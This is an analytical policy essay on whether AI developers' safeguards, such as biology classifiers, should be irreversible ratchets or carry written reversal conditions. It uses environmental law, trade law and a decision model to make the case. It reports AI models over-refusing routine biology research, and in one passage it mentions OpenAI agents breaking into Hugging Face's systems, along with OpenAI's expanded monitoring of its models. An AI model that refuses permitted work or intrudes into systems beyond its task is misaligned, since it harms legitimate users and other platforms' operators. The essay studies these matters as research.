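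This is less true when customers keep using old models for years, or when a developer also sells small, cheap models that stay below the threshold. The danger also depends on more than the model. If better vaccines or stricter checks on DNA orders made a biological attack much harder, the developer might need less protection on all its models, and that change could last.

Another weakness of the argument is that if honest stand-downs are rare and brief, allowing them under strict conditions also does little harm. A ratchet is better only if mistaken or self-interested stand-downs would otherwise be common. That depends on whether companies under commercial pressure can get around a written condition more easily than a flat ban.

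### The Clean Water Act's rule against backsliding

US water law has a rule close to the moderate ratchet. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit that limits how much of each pollutant it may discharge. In 1987, Congress added section 402(o), which restricts officials from loosening these limits when they renew or modify a permit. Legal Planet's *Legal Safeguards Against Deregulation* (2025) explains that Congress foresaw a backlash against environmental standards. Because of such rules, an administration that dislikes the standards can generally remove only recent ones that have not yet taken effect.

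The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees the permits, and its *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) describes two situations that the prohibition covers. In the first, an official sets a limit by professional judgement, and the EPA later issues a less strict national guideline. The official may not loosen the permit to match it. In the second, the limit comes from a state's own standards for treatment or water quality. The official may loosen it only under separate conditions, which depend on whether the water already meets those standards.

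A limit set by an official's judgement closely resembles a precautionary activation, because the official imposes a protection before there is a settled standard. Congress decided that if the eventual standard turns out to be milder, the earlier protection should generally stay.

The U.S. Code text also lists exceptions, six by EPA's count. Five have a plausible counterpart for the biology model, though those given here are only illustrations.

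| Ground for a looser permit limit | Possible counterpart for the biology model |
|---|---|
| Substantial changes to the facility since the permit | The developer retrains the model without data on pathogens |
| New information that would have justified a looser limit at the time | A trial finds that novices gain nothing from the model |
| A technical or legal mistake in writing the permit | A scoring error made the model look more capable than it was |
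| Events outside the permit holder's control, with no reasonable remedy | A disaster disables the classifier's data centre |
| A modification under certain other sections of the Act | No clear counterpart |
| The holder ran the required equipment properly and still missed the limit | The classifier works as designed but is less robust than the developer promised |

Congress attached conditions to these grounds. Revised regulations, guidance or test methods do not count as new information. When officials recalculate how much pollution each source may add to shared water, they may use the new figures to loosen a limit only if the total discharge falls. Reductions do not count if they come from another polluter shutting down for unrelated reasons or cleaning up to comply with the law. This condition is the closest the Act comes to the moderate ratchet, since one limit may loosen only if the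 water as a whole gets cleaner.

Even when an exception applies, a new limit may not be looser than the national guidelines in force at the time or cause a breach of the water quality standard. EPA gives the example of a company with a limit of 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre that asks for 100, the amount it discharges. The water does not meet the standard, but new modelling shows that it would if the limit were 75, so the company can have 75 but not 100.

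*Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*, Elder's memo to EPA's regional offices from about 1989, describes a company that discharges six times its limit and asks for relief because it installed the right equipment and ran it properly. The company is denied relief because the water will not meet its standard unless the company meets the existing limit. For AI, the exception for equipment that falls short would be the most dangerous one to copy without a similar minimum standard, because a developer could promise a robust classifier, build a poor one and then have the requirement lowered to match.

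Regulators do use the exceptions, and in *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA* (2021) a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's use of one against a ranch owner's challenge. People also disagree over whether a permit has been loosened at all. LexBlog describes a case in which an environmental group, NWEA, objected when officials deleted an open-ended condition about the state of the water receiving a discharge. The court held that this was not backsliding, because the condition was not itself a limit on the discharge and no actual limit had changed. An AI developer could similarly delete a broad promise to keep risk low, leave every specific safeguard in place, and say that it had loosened nothing.

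Congress wrote section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act to resist the kind of pressure that worries supporters of a ratchet, but it still allowed exceptions for errors, new facts and limits that a permit holder could not meet. Without those exceptions, a company with a miscalculated limit would have had little choice but to lobby against the rule itself. Congress amended other parts of section 402 in 1992, 2000, 2008, 2014 and 2019 but left the rule against backsliding unchanged. This suggests that a ratchet with listed exceptions can last, but it doesn't show that one without exceptions would have failed, because Congress never tried one.

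Some of the rule would be hard to transfer to AI. Officials can measure milligrams per litre, but there is no agreed unit for the strength of a classifier. Excluding new test methods would also have a much larger effect in AI, because much of the fresh evidence about a model is likely to come from better test methods. A developer under the same exclusion would lose its main route to a stand-down.

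Another problem is that Anthropic can narrow the threshold above which its ASL-3 floor applies. US air pollution law offers a remedy. Legal Planet explains that when regulators relax a national air quality standard, section 172 of the Clean Air Act requires areas that had not met the old standard to have controls at least as strict as those that applied before the change. An equivalent rule for AI would keep the ASL-3 protections on every model that needed them under the old threshold, even after the company adopted a narrower one.

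These rules bind companies and agencies from outside, whereas a developer's board can amend the policy that contains its own ratchet. National governments can likewise amend their own environmental laws. Mitchell and Munro, in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, describe an emerging principle that would prohibit states from weakening their domestic protections. They call it timely because governments around the world have been rolling such protections back.

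## The case for written conditions of reversal

People will trust a developer's ratchet less if they know its board can repeal it. Supporters of written reversal conditions can cite this weakness, along with the effect of a permanent rule on the people who assess a model and the burden of a safeguard that the model did not need.

### Promises that people expect a company to keep

Suppose the developer of the biology model promises never to remove the classifier while it offers the model, hoping to reassure governments and persuade rivals to promise the same. Neither will happen unless they expect the developer to keep its word when that becomes difficult. They will therefore consider cases such as a large trial finding that novices gain nothing from the model, while the classifier still blocks vaccine researchers. Few people would expect a company to keep the classifier then, and a rival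 has no reason to match a promise it expects the developer to break.

Under a reversible trigger, a developer promises to keep a safety classifier unless a trial of a stated kind clears the model. This promises less than a flat ban on removing the classifier, but outsiders have more reason to believe it and can recognise a breach more easily. Under a flat ban, a company breaks its word whether it drops the classifier after an honest trial or after losing a contract, and in either case it can say that the promise was unreasonable. If the company wrote down a condition beforehand, an observer can check whether the trial took place and met it.

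GovAI uses a similar argument to defend Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, and it had already thought a pause was unlikely. Stating the conditions for reversal in the original commitment is even more honest than rewriting it later, because people learn the terms before they rely on the promise.

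Anthropic's history complicates this argument, because its escape clause did little for its credibility. The clause was in a footnote all along, but many readers still took the commitment to pause as binding. GovAI writes that Anthropic failed to correct that impression, and that some people lost trust in its promises after the change.

The escape clause did not prevent the rewrite either. It covered only competitors' conduct, whereas Anthropic gave three reasons for the new policy: ambiguous evidence about its models, a political climate hostile to regulation, and high-level requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. A written exit helps only in circumstances its drafters foresaw, and a company in any other difficulty will still want to rewrite the policy.

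A promise can also influence a company's own staff when outsiders, including rivals, doubt it. GovAI notes that the commitment to pause raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 policy at Anthropic, thinks such policies never had to be ironclad to work, because companies try to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they have set in public. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like its policy. But a reversible trigger can have the same effect if its condition is clear enough that ignoring it would embarrass the company.

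### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy concerns Anthropic's assessment of its own models. The 2025 edition had a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI research, both above the threshold that led to the Opus 4 activation. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach both within two years. Karnofsky believed the company could not build the required protections in that time unless it stopped developing models, possibly for years, or slowed down so much that the effect was similar.

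A finding that a model had crossed either threshold would therefore have greatly damaged the company. Karnofsky says he felt "enormous" pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the protections were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. GovAI lists the same incentive among the reasons for the new policy and adds that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

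Karnofsky also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable will work hard to meet its letter and neglect its purpose. Anthropic's security standard led to a large effort to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. He calls this a fairly good bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements in general security. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. Others thought it required less, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, a strict ratchet could have locked in a burdensome control that the standard did not require.

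He also worries that if a safety policy imposes large burdens for a modest benefit, people inside and outside the company may come to dislike safety work in general.

Karnofsky argues against rigid commitments in general. He proposes making fewer of them and publishing safety goals and regular risk reports instead. Applying his account to stand-downs is an inference. If staff know that a finding will bind the company permanently, they have more reason to avoid making it than if better evidence could later release the company. On that reasoning, reversal conditions should make assessments more honest. They may also lead developers to act earlier, a claim that a decision model can make precise.

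The old rule was already reversible on paper, which weakens the inference. Anthropic could have resumed work as soon as it met the required standard, but the pressure arose because the standard seemed out of reach. A reversal condition will relieve that pressure only if the developer has a realistic prospect of meeting it. By contrast, Anthropic activated the protections on Opus 4 without proof of danger, at a cost that it later called reasonable. The people making these judgements may care more about the size of the burden than about how long it lasts.

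A reversal condition can also postpone the pressure to find a model harmless. The staff who hoped for that result before the biology model's release will hope for it again when they run the trial that could remove its classifier, and by then customers will be complaining. A developer can reduce this problem by assigning the trial to people who gain nothing from its result.

Karnofsky has very little confidence that anyone can specify in advance when a company should pause on its own, and the same doubt may apply to specifying when to lift a safeguard. A trial designed in 2025 might be poorly suited to the models and attackers of 2027. Karnofsky also works for the company concerned and is defending a policy he wrote, although his admission of internal pressure does not flatter him or the company.

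After Anthropic published its account of the Opus 4 protections, staff had to decide many requests for exemptions and changes to the classifiers. Colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain a change in the next update of that account. He praises this practice, which he thinks discouraged changes that added risk without ruling any of them out.

### What an unneeded safeguard costs

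Researchers have measured how much extra computing and how many extra refusals result from the type of classifier Anthropic uses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read users' prompts and another to read the model's answers as they appeared. Both followed written rules on which content about chemical weapons to block and which to allow. Together they added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on Anthropic's public service by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reports in its announcement of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 conversations.

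A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needs much less computing. A very small detector reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1 per cent.

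The improvement in refusals was smaller than the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent suggests, because a system of the earlier design refused only 0.073 per cent of queries when Cunningham and colleagues measured it themselves. The computation required fell much further than the refusal rate, and two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

| System measured by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost, with the earlier design at 100 | Production queries refused |
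|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A refusal rate averaged over all traffic does not show which users are refused most. If 1 query in 100 concerns biology and every refusal falls on one of those, an overall refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means that 5 per cent of biology queries are refused.

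Tests on biological work have found far higher rates. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them in two software set-ups, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. The 16 combinations of model and set-up refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the tasks, and Anthropic's Opus models refused the most. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had reasoned about the request. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40 per cent of the tasks and the model declined 4 per cent.

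The same team wrote 46 tasks that hid a real hazard, for instance in an attached sequence file. Nearly every combination refused these less often than the routine tasks. The filters apparently reacted to alarming words, which were present in the routine tasks but mostly absent from the hazardous ones. So a developer can infer little from a high refusal rate about how much protection the filters provide.

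*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using 141 protein-design prompts that kept the task the same and varied only how dangerous the target protein or organism was. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was 65 per cent worse than its predecessors at separating risky targets from harmless ones, and no better at catching the risky ones. The paper also notes that one refusal in an automated chain of design steps ends the whole run.

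The people who ran the two studies work mainly at companies that would benefit from fewer refusals. Wintermute and colleagues caution that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a careful developer could reasonably refuse some of them.

Accounts from working scientists are less systematic. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher who answered the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines describes safeguards getting in the way of legitimate work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher reports asking six models about a method for removing human cells from a patient's sample so that laboratories can study the microbes in it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but Anthropic's earlier Opus 5 and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered. A colleague with expertise in the subject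 rated the best answers from two of the open models above Opus 5's. This was one question with one judge, but it shows how a blocked researcher can turn to another model.

The broadest block came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that stopped it answering almost all biology queries. Blocked questions went to a less capable model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from users, including a doctor whose question about cancer research the model would not answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose this approach so that people in other fields could use the model while it refined the classifier. In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier and reported about 85 per cent fewer biology-related diversions in its own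 testing. It said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Other safeguards use far more computing than the newest classifiers. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its own models during training and testing. Small detectors check all the text a model generates, and larger automated systems investigate anything suspicious, examining the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available to them. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to training it), and says the figure varies substantially by workload. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson's statement that the estimate reflects internal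 research, so it doesn't measure what a customer would pay.

### When safeguards get cheaper

Better classifiers weaken the argument for removing them to cut costs. If a classifier adds 1 per cent to computing costs and blocks 1 query in 2,000, a developer gains little by removing it, but a mistaken removal is as dangerous as before.

The refusals are harder to dismiss. Fable 5 appeared months after the cheaper design, and Anthropic still chose to block nearly all of biology. How much a classifier blocks depends on the developer's choices as well as on the technology. Anthropic reduced the burden by rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it, while keeping a classifier in place throughout. Exemptions for vetted laboratories can reduce the burden further. To address most of the harm to biologists, developers therefore need permission to narrow a safeguard, but they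 seldom need to remove it.

Even so, developers need to write down the conditions for narrowing a safeguard. In July, Fable 5 users were told that its safeguards were "intentionally broad right now", which gave biologists no idea what would have to happen before they were narrowed. When Anthropic narrowed the classifier, it said the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, but its announcement gave no figure for the dangerous requests that get through. If the company had stated a maximum for that figure in June, outsiders could have compared the August version with it.

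A strict ratchet would have forbidden the August change. Anthropic says that without a very broad classifier at launch, it would have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months. Under a ratchet, the company would have had to choose between a long delay, permanently blocking biologists from using the model, and launching with a narrower classifier before it had finished the research.

Cheaper classifiers also don't reduce the cost of the most expensive safeguards. OpenAI said in August that stronger security for its research had brought great cost and delay, and that a significant number of workloads remained paused. Written conditions for ending a safeguard are most valuable for intensive monitoring and halts to training, because these are the hardest for a company to sustain indefinitely.

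### Temporary exceptions in trade law

Governments have faced a similar problem with tariffs. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise one another to keep trade barriers low. Under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, a member may temporarily raise a barrier if a surge in imports seriously injures a domestic industry or threatens to. Trade law calls this temporary exception a "safeguard", whereas in AI safety policy the word refers to the protections a developer promises.

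The agreement sets strict limits on the exception. The government must first investigate, hear the interested parties and publish its reasons. The barrier may last four years, or up to eight if the government shows that it is still necessary and that the industry is adjusting. If the barrier will last more than a year, the government must relax it at regular intervals. If it will last more than three, the government must also review it by the halfway point and, where appropriate, withdraw it or relax it faster. In an emergency, a government can act on preliminary evidence for up to 200 days, but it must refund the duties if the full investigation does not confirm the injury.

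Scheduled reviews and gradual withdrawal suit AI better than the automatic expiry in that emergency rule. If precautionary activation followed the rule, a developer would switch a safeguard on early, finish its investigation by a deadline, and switch the safeguard off if the investigation did not confirm the danger. For Opus 4, a 200-day limit would have run out in December 2025. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence either way more than nine months after the activation, so the protections would have lapsed because the evidence was slow to arrive. Unlike a wrongly charged duty, which an importer can get back, a release of dangerous knowledge cannot be reversed.

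The WTO's time limits fit better if lowering safeguards is treated as the exception. Under similar terms, a developer that lowered its safeguards because a competitor had none would have to restore them after a fixed period unless it showed that the reason still held. Neither Anthropic's old escape clause nor OpenAI's current one has such a limit.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) explains why governments want such exceptions. In its model, two governments repeatedly set trade barriers. Both gain from keeping them low, but either may occasionally face an unforeseeable surge of domestic pressure for protection. Without an exception, a government under heavy pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. With one, the government can raise its barriers for a while, accept a penalty agreed in advance, and then return to the agreement.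 Governments are more willing to sign an agreement of this kind, and it lasts longer.

If the cost of using the exception is too low, governments use it all the time and the promise means little, but if the cost is too high, they break the agreement instead. Governments also need a way to confirm that the cost has been paid, which Rosendorff and Milner regard as a central job of the international institution.

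By that standard, Anthropic's old escape clause was easy to invoke, since it required little more than an acknowledgement and some lobbying. OpenAI's is somewhat harder to invoke, because the company must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In both cases the company itself would decide whether it had met the terms.

The model describes an agreement between parties who can punish each other, so it applies better to a pact among several developers than to one company's promise. In 2002, for example, the United States put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel imports for a planned three years. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in November 2003 that the tariffs broke the agreement, and the European Union prepared to retaliate. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs the following month. A developer that writes its own reversal conditions has no such judges, and its competitors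 may be pleased to see it loosen its safeguards.

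## How the chance of reversal changes the decision to act

A developer that expects to be unable to remove a safeguard later has a reason to delay adopting it. A short calculation shows how strong that reason is and when a ratchet is still the better rule.

### The costs of waiting and acting

Suppose the developer will offer the biology model for two years and is running a four-month trial with novices. It can switch the classifier on now or wait for the result. The numbers are illustrative.

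| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the model is dangerous | Varies |
| c | Monthly cost of the classifier, including blocked honest work | 1 |
| H | Monthly harm that the classifier prevents if the model is dangerous | 10 |
| N | Months for which the developer offers the model | 24 |
| n | Months until the trial result | 4 |
| q | Chance that the trial wrongly clears a dangerous model | 0.1 |

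The classifier prevents nothing if the model is harmless, and the trial always clears a harmless model. The trial is equally reliable whether or not the classifier is already running. The developer runs the classifier if the trial finds danger and doesn't run it after a clean result, unless a ratchet forbids removing it.

After the trial, the average monthly loss from a dangerous model is A = (1 − q)c + qH, which is 1.9 in the example. The trial usually exposes the danger, and the developer then pays c per month for the classifier. With probability q, the trial misses the danger and the harm, H per month, continues.

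| Choice | Expected cost before the result | Expected cost after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the trial | pHn | pA(N − n) |
| Switch on now, reversible trigger | cn | pA(N − n) |
| Switch on now, ratchet | cn | c(N − n) |

Waiting and the reversible trigger differ only in the months before the result, when one costs pH a month and the other costs c. The reversible trigger is therefore worth pulling when

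p > c/H

which is 10 per cent in the example. The length and quality of the trial have no effect on this threshold, because the developer ends up in the same position after the trial whichever choice it made.

The ratchet costs cN in total, and it is worth pulling only when that is less than the cost of waiting:

p > cN / (Hn + [(1 − q)c + qH](N − n))

In the example, this threshold is about 31 per cent. If the staff put the chance of danger at 20 per cent, they should switch the classifier on under a reversible trigger but leave it off under a ratchet. If the model is in fact dangerous, the ratchet, which its supporters wanted for safety, would leave it without a classifier for at least four months.

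The gap does not depend on these particular numbers. As long as the trial catches some dangerous models, A is lower than H, which keeps the ratchet's threshold above c/H. The two thresholds are equal only if the result never arrives while the model is on offer or the trial clears every dangerous model.

| Probability of danger | Wait | Reversible trigger | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 | 5.9 | 24 |
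| 20% | 15.6 | 11.6 | 24 |
| 40% | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24 |
| 60% | 46.8 | 26.8 | 24 |

At 20 per cent, a developer bound by the ratchet waits, which has an expected cost of 15.6. The reversible trigger would reduce that by 4, because it avoids an expected harm of 8 before the result and costs 4 to run.

### Where the ratchet is cheaper

At a probability of 60 per cent, the ratchet is the cheapest choice in the table. In general, if the developer would switch the classifier on under either rule, the ratchet costs less when

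q > c(1 − p) / (p(H − c))

With a trial that errs 10 per cent of the time, this happens once the probability of danger is above about 53 per cent.

If 100 models each have a 60 per cent chance of being dangerous, about 60 will be dangerous and 40 harmless. The trial clears all 40 harmless models and, by mistake, 6 of the dangerous ones, so 13 per cent of the 46 cleared models are dangerous. That is above the 10 per cent risk at which the classifier is worth running, so the developer should not have switched it off. The ratchet does better here because it keeps the classifier on when the evidence is too weak to justify switching it off.

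A better reversal condition would stop it too. If the developer must obtain clean results from two trials that err independently, it wrongly clears a dangerous model only 1 per cent of the time. If the second trial takes no extra time, the expected loss from the reversible trigger at 60 per cent falls from 26.8 to about 17, well below the ratchet's 24. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two trials that use the same poor method of drawing out the model's abilities will probably make the same mistake.

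### What moves the thresholds

Each row of the next table changes one number in the example and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Reversible trigger worth pulling above | Ratchet worth pulling above | Ratchet cheaper than reversible trigger above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 31% | 53% |
| Harm of 1,000 a month | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Classifier costs 0.1 a month | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Safeguard costs 5 a month | 50% | 80% | 91% |
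| Trial takes 12 months | 10% | 17% | 53% |
| Trial errs 1% of the time | 10% | 39% | 92% |

The row for a harm of 1,000 gives the strongest reason not to worry about delay. A developer that took full account of such a harm would switch the classifier on under either rule at any probability above 0.4 per cent. The rules lead to different decisions only between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent, and no trial can estimate a model's probability of being dangerous that precisely. Above 1 per cent, the ratchet also has the lower expected loss, because a trial that misses one dangerous model in ten is far too weak to justify removing protection against such a large harm.

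The gap is also narrower for cheap safeguards, such as the newest classifiers, and widest for expensive measures. In the example, a halt to training that costs 5 a month is worth starting at 50 per cent if the developer can end it, but only at 80 per cent if not.

A more accurate trial makes it safer to wait for the result, which weakens the case for committing to a ratchet in advance. A slower trial strengthens that case, because a developer that waits a year for a result leaves a dangerous model unprotected for a year.

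Developers should be able to trigger safeguards that take few resources to run or that they can remove if the danger turns out not to exist. Either property lowers the probability of danger at which acting is worthwhile. Anthropic's precautionary activation of safeguards for Opus 4 fits this account, but one case can't show that the chance of removing them was decisive.

### Pressure on the stand-down

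The analysis so far has assumed that the trial is equally reliable before and after activation. This assumption favors the reversible trigger, because complaints about a running classifier may make staff more willing to accept a clean result.

Let s be the chance that a stand-down decision wrongly clears a dangerous model, while a first assessment still errs with probability q. The reversible trigger then loses its advantage over waiting when

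s > q + n(pH − c) / (p(N − n)(H − c))

With the original numbers and a 20 per cent chance of danger, the threshold is a stand-down error of about 21 per cent, roughly twice the error of the first assessment. Above it, the developer does better to leave the classifier off and wait for the trial, as it would under a ratchet. Early activation gains four months of protection, but a wrong stand-down loses twenty, so a modest increase in errors is enough to cancel the gain.

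At 40 per cent, the developer would pull the ratchet, and the ratchet becomes cheaper than the reversible trigger once the stand-down error passes about 17 per cent. The reversible trigger tolerates the most error at the probability where waiting and the ratchet cost the same, about 31 per cent. There the limit is

(n + q(N − n)) / N

or 25 per cent. The cost of the classifier and the size of the harm have dropped out. The limit equals the share of a dangerous model's life that goes unprotected, on average, if the developer waits: four months for certain, and one chance in ten of the other twenty. If stand-downs err more often than that, the reversible trigger is never the cheapest choice, at any probability of danger. A quick trial makes the limit stricter. With a result after one month, it is about 14 per cent.

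Supporters of a reversible trigger can reply that first assessments also come under pressure, especially when a finding of danger would be permanent. If first assessments and reversal decisions both err 30 per cent of the time, the reversible trigger again has the lowest expected loss at a 20 per cent chance of danger, at 18.8 against 22.8 for waiting. The case against it therefore depends on the difference between the two error rates, which a developer can reduce by having the same independent people make both decisions.

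### Irreversible choices in economics

Economists worked out this idea for land and pollution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers wild land that people can develop now or later but cannot restore. If they expect to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because they can still develop it afterwards. This value exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that it cannot exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole, at least when the choice is between full development and none. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that there is nothing to gain by delay if no further information can settle the question.

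For the biology model, a reversible safeguard preserves the most options. The developer can switch the classifier on now and remove it later, whereas a ratchet would prevent it from saving money if the model turned out to be harmless. If the developer waits, it can still switch the classifier on, but someone may have obtained dangerous help by then. Quasi-option value depends on information, however, so the right to remove the classifier is worth nothing if no trial can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

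Companies face a similar problem when they invest. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares the environmental idea with work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who found that waiting has value when an investment is irreversible and its returns are uncertain. Dixit had earlier studied companies that pay to enter a market and pay again to leave. Such a company waits to enter until prices are well above the level that would cover its costs. Once in, it tolerates losses for a while because it would have to pay to return if it left.

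A large set-up cost has the same effect, even if the rules allow the developer to remove the safeguard. Suppose installing the classifier costs 8, equal to eight months of running costs. The developer pays this for certain if it acts now, but only after a finding of danger if it waits. The threshold for the reversible trigger rises from 10 to about 25 per cent, and for the ratchet from 31 to about 38 per cent. Permission to remove the safeguard therefore does not by itself make a trigger cheap. Building the classifier in advance also helps, because the developer has then already paid the set-up cost when it decides whether to act.

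In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility with opposite effects. Money spent on a policy cannot be recovered, which favours waiting, but environmental damage may also be permanent, which favours acting now. His basic policy is close to a ratchet because it cuts emissions once and for all and its whole cost is sunk. The social cost of the pollution fluctuates unpredictably, so it is best to act when that cost reaches a threshold. Uncertainty raises this threshold above the one from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For example, with a discount rate of 4 per cent and a social cost that has no trend but a yearly volatility of 20 per cent, his formula gives a threshold twice the ordinary one. With a volatility of 40 per cent, it is about 3.7 times as high as the ordinary one.

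Pindyck also reports two findings from Charles Kolstad's models of climate policy. In one model, where people learn over time, temporary cuts in emissions did better than permanent ones. In another, faster learning led to lower initial emissions if the policy had no sunk cost, but if part of the cost was sunk, uncertainty could raise or lower them. Both comparisons resemble the one between a reversible trigger and a ratchet, although greenhouse gases build up in the air, while the monthly harm in the biology example does not accumulate.

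Suppose that a dangerous model in the example also causes permanent damage, a one-off loss of 60, as soon as it goes unprotected, whether before the trial or after a wrong stand-down. The reversible trigger is now worth pulling when the probability of danger is above about 4 per cent, and the ratchet when it is above about 17 per cent. Above about 45 per cent, the ratchet has the lower expected loss of the two. Irreversible harm is a reason to act earlier under both rules, and it strengthens the case for the ratchet as a guard against careless stand-downs, but the reversible trigger still has the lower threshold.

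Uncertainty does not always justify early action, even when science is likely to improve. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two imaginary economies that face the same risk from a possibly toxic good, in one of which people expect to learn more from research. Those people have a reason to consume more now, since they can cut back later if the news is bad. They also have a reason to consume less, since their later choices will depend on the news, which makes their future riskier as seen from today. The second reason outweighs the first only if a person's prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice her aversion to risk. Gollier and colleagues call these conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

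*Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) concludes that uncertainty makes flexibility more valuable, but that this is a weak economic basis for precaution because other effects interfere. In the biology example, the developer cares only about average losses, so the prospect of a trial does not change whether it should pull the reversible trigger. A developer that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes would act at a lower probability threshold, much as if H were larger.

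### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the trial always clears a harmless model. Real trials can be inconclusive, as Anthropic found with Opus 4. If the trial fails to clear a harmless model half the time, and the developer then runs the classifier as a precaution, the reversible trigger's threshold stays at 10 per cent. But the expected loss from waiting rises, so the ratchet's threshold falls from 31 to about 21 per cent, which brings the two rules closer together.

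A developer also releases one model after another, and a ratchet that covers all of them lasts longer, which makes activating the safeguard more expensive. If the safeguard has to run for 48 months, the threshold for activating it is about 39 per cent, and this approaches 53 per cent as the period grows. The ratchet discourages activation less, or even encourages it, if the later models will probably be dangerous anyway, because the developer would then need the classifier under any rule. Early activation also gives staff practice that makes the next safeguard cheaper, which favours acting early under either rule.

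Reputation can raise or lower the threshold for acting. If a developer expects critics to treat any stand-down as a retreat, reversing will damage its reputation even when the policy allows it. A reputational loss of 4 for each stand-down would raise the reversible trigger's threshold from 10 to about 18 per cent. Publishing the reversal condition in advance should reduce that loss. A developer would also lose reputation if it waited and then turned out to have sold a dangerous model, and that risk lowers the threshold under both rules.

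The most serious omission is that a developer bears only part of the harm. Suppose a dangerous model does harm worth 1,000 a month and the developer bears only 1 per cent of it, through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer will decide as if the harm, H, were 10 a month. At a 20 per cent chance of danger, it would use a reversible trigger but not a ratchet. The expected harm of leaving the model in use is 200 a month in total, but only 2 a month to the developer.

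| What happens at a 20 per cent chance of danger | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|
| Developer must pull the ratchet | 24 |
| Developer pulls the reversible trigger | 408 |
| Developer is free to choose, and waits rather than pull the ratchet | 1,204 |

The ratchet gives the best result if a regulator can make the developer use it, and the worst if the developer decides for itself. Most of the loss of 408 comes from dangerous models that the trial wrongly cleared, so a stricter condition for switching the classifier off would reduce it. Suppose the stricter condition wrongly clears only 1 per cent of dangerous models but also fails a quarter of harmless ones. The loss to everyone then falls to about 52. The developer's own threshold for acting rises to about 15 per cent, which is still low enough for it to switch the classifier on. This solution depends on a test with error rates that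 low.

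## Whether tests can show that a safeguard is no longer needed

Supporters of a ratchet and supporters of a reversible trigger first disagree about whether developers can have a test reliable enough to show that a safeguard is no longer needed. The decision model used assumed error rates, with a trial wrongly clearing a dangerous model 1 time in 10, or 1 time in 100 under the stricter condition. To measure the real rate, testers would need a set of models already known to be dangerous, which they don't have. They have to estimate it from the ways a test can miss an ability that a model has.

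### Why a weak result may not mean a weak model

A low score can come from a weak model or from testers who failed to draw out a strong model's full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability that testers draw out and what a skilled, patient user could draw out. It makes a model look weaker than it is, so it always biases a developer's decision towards removing safeguards.

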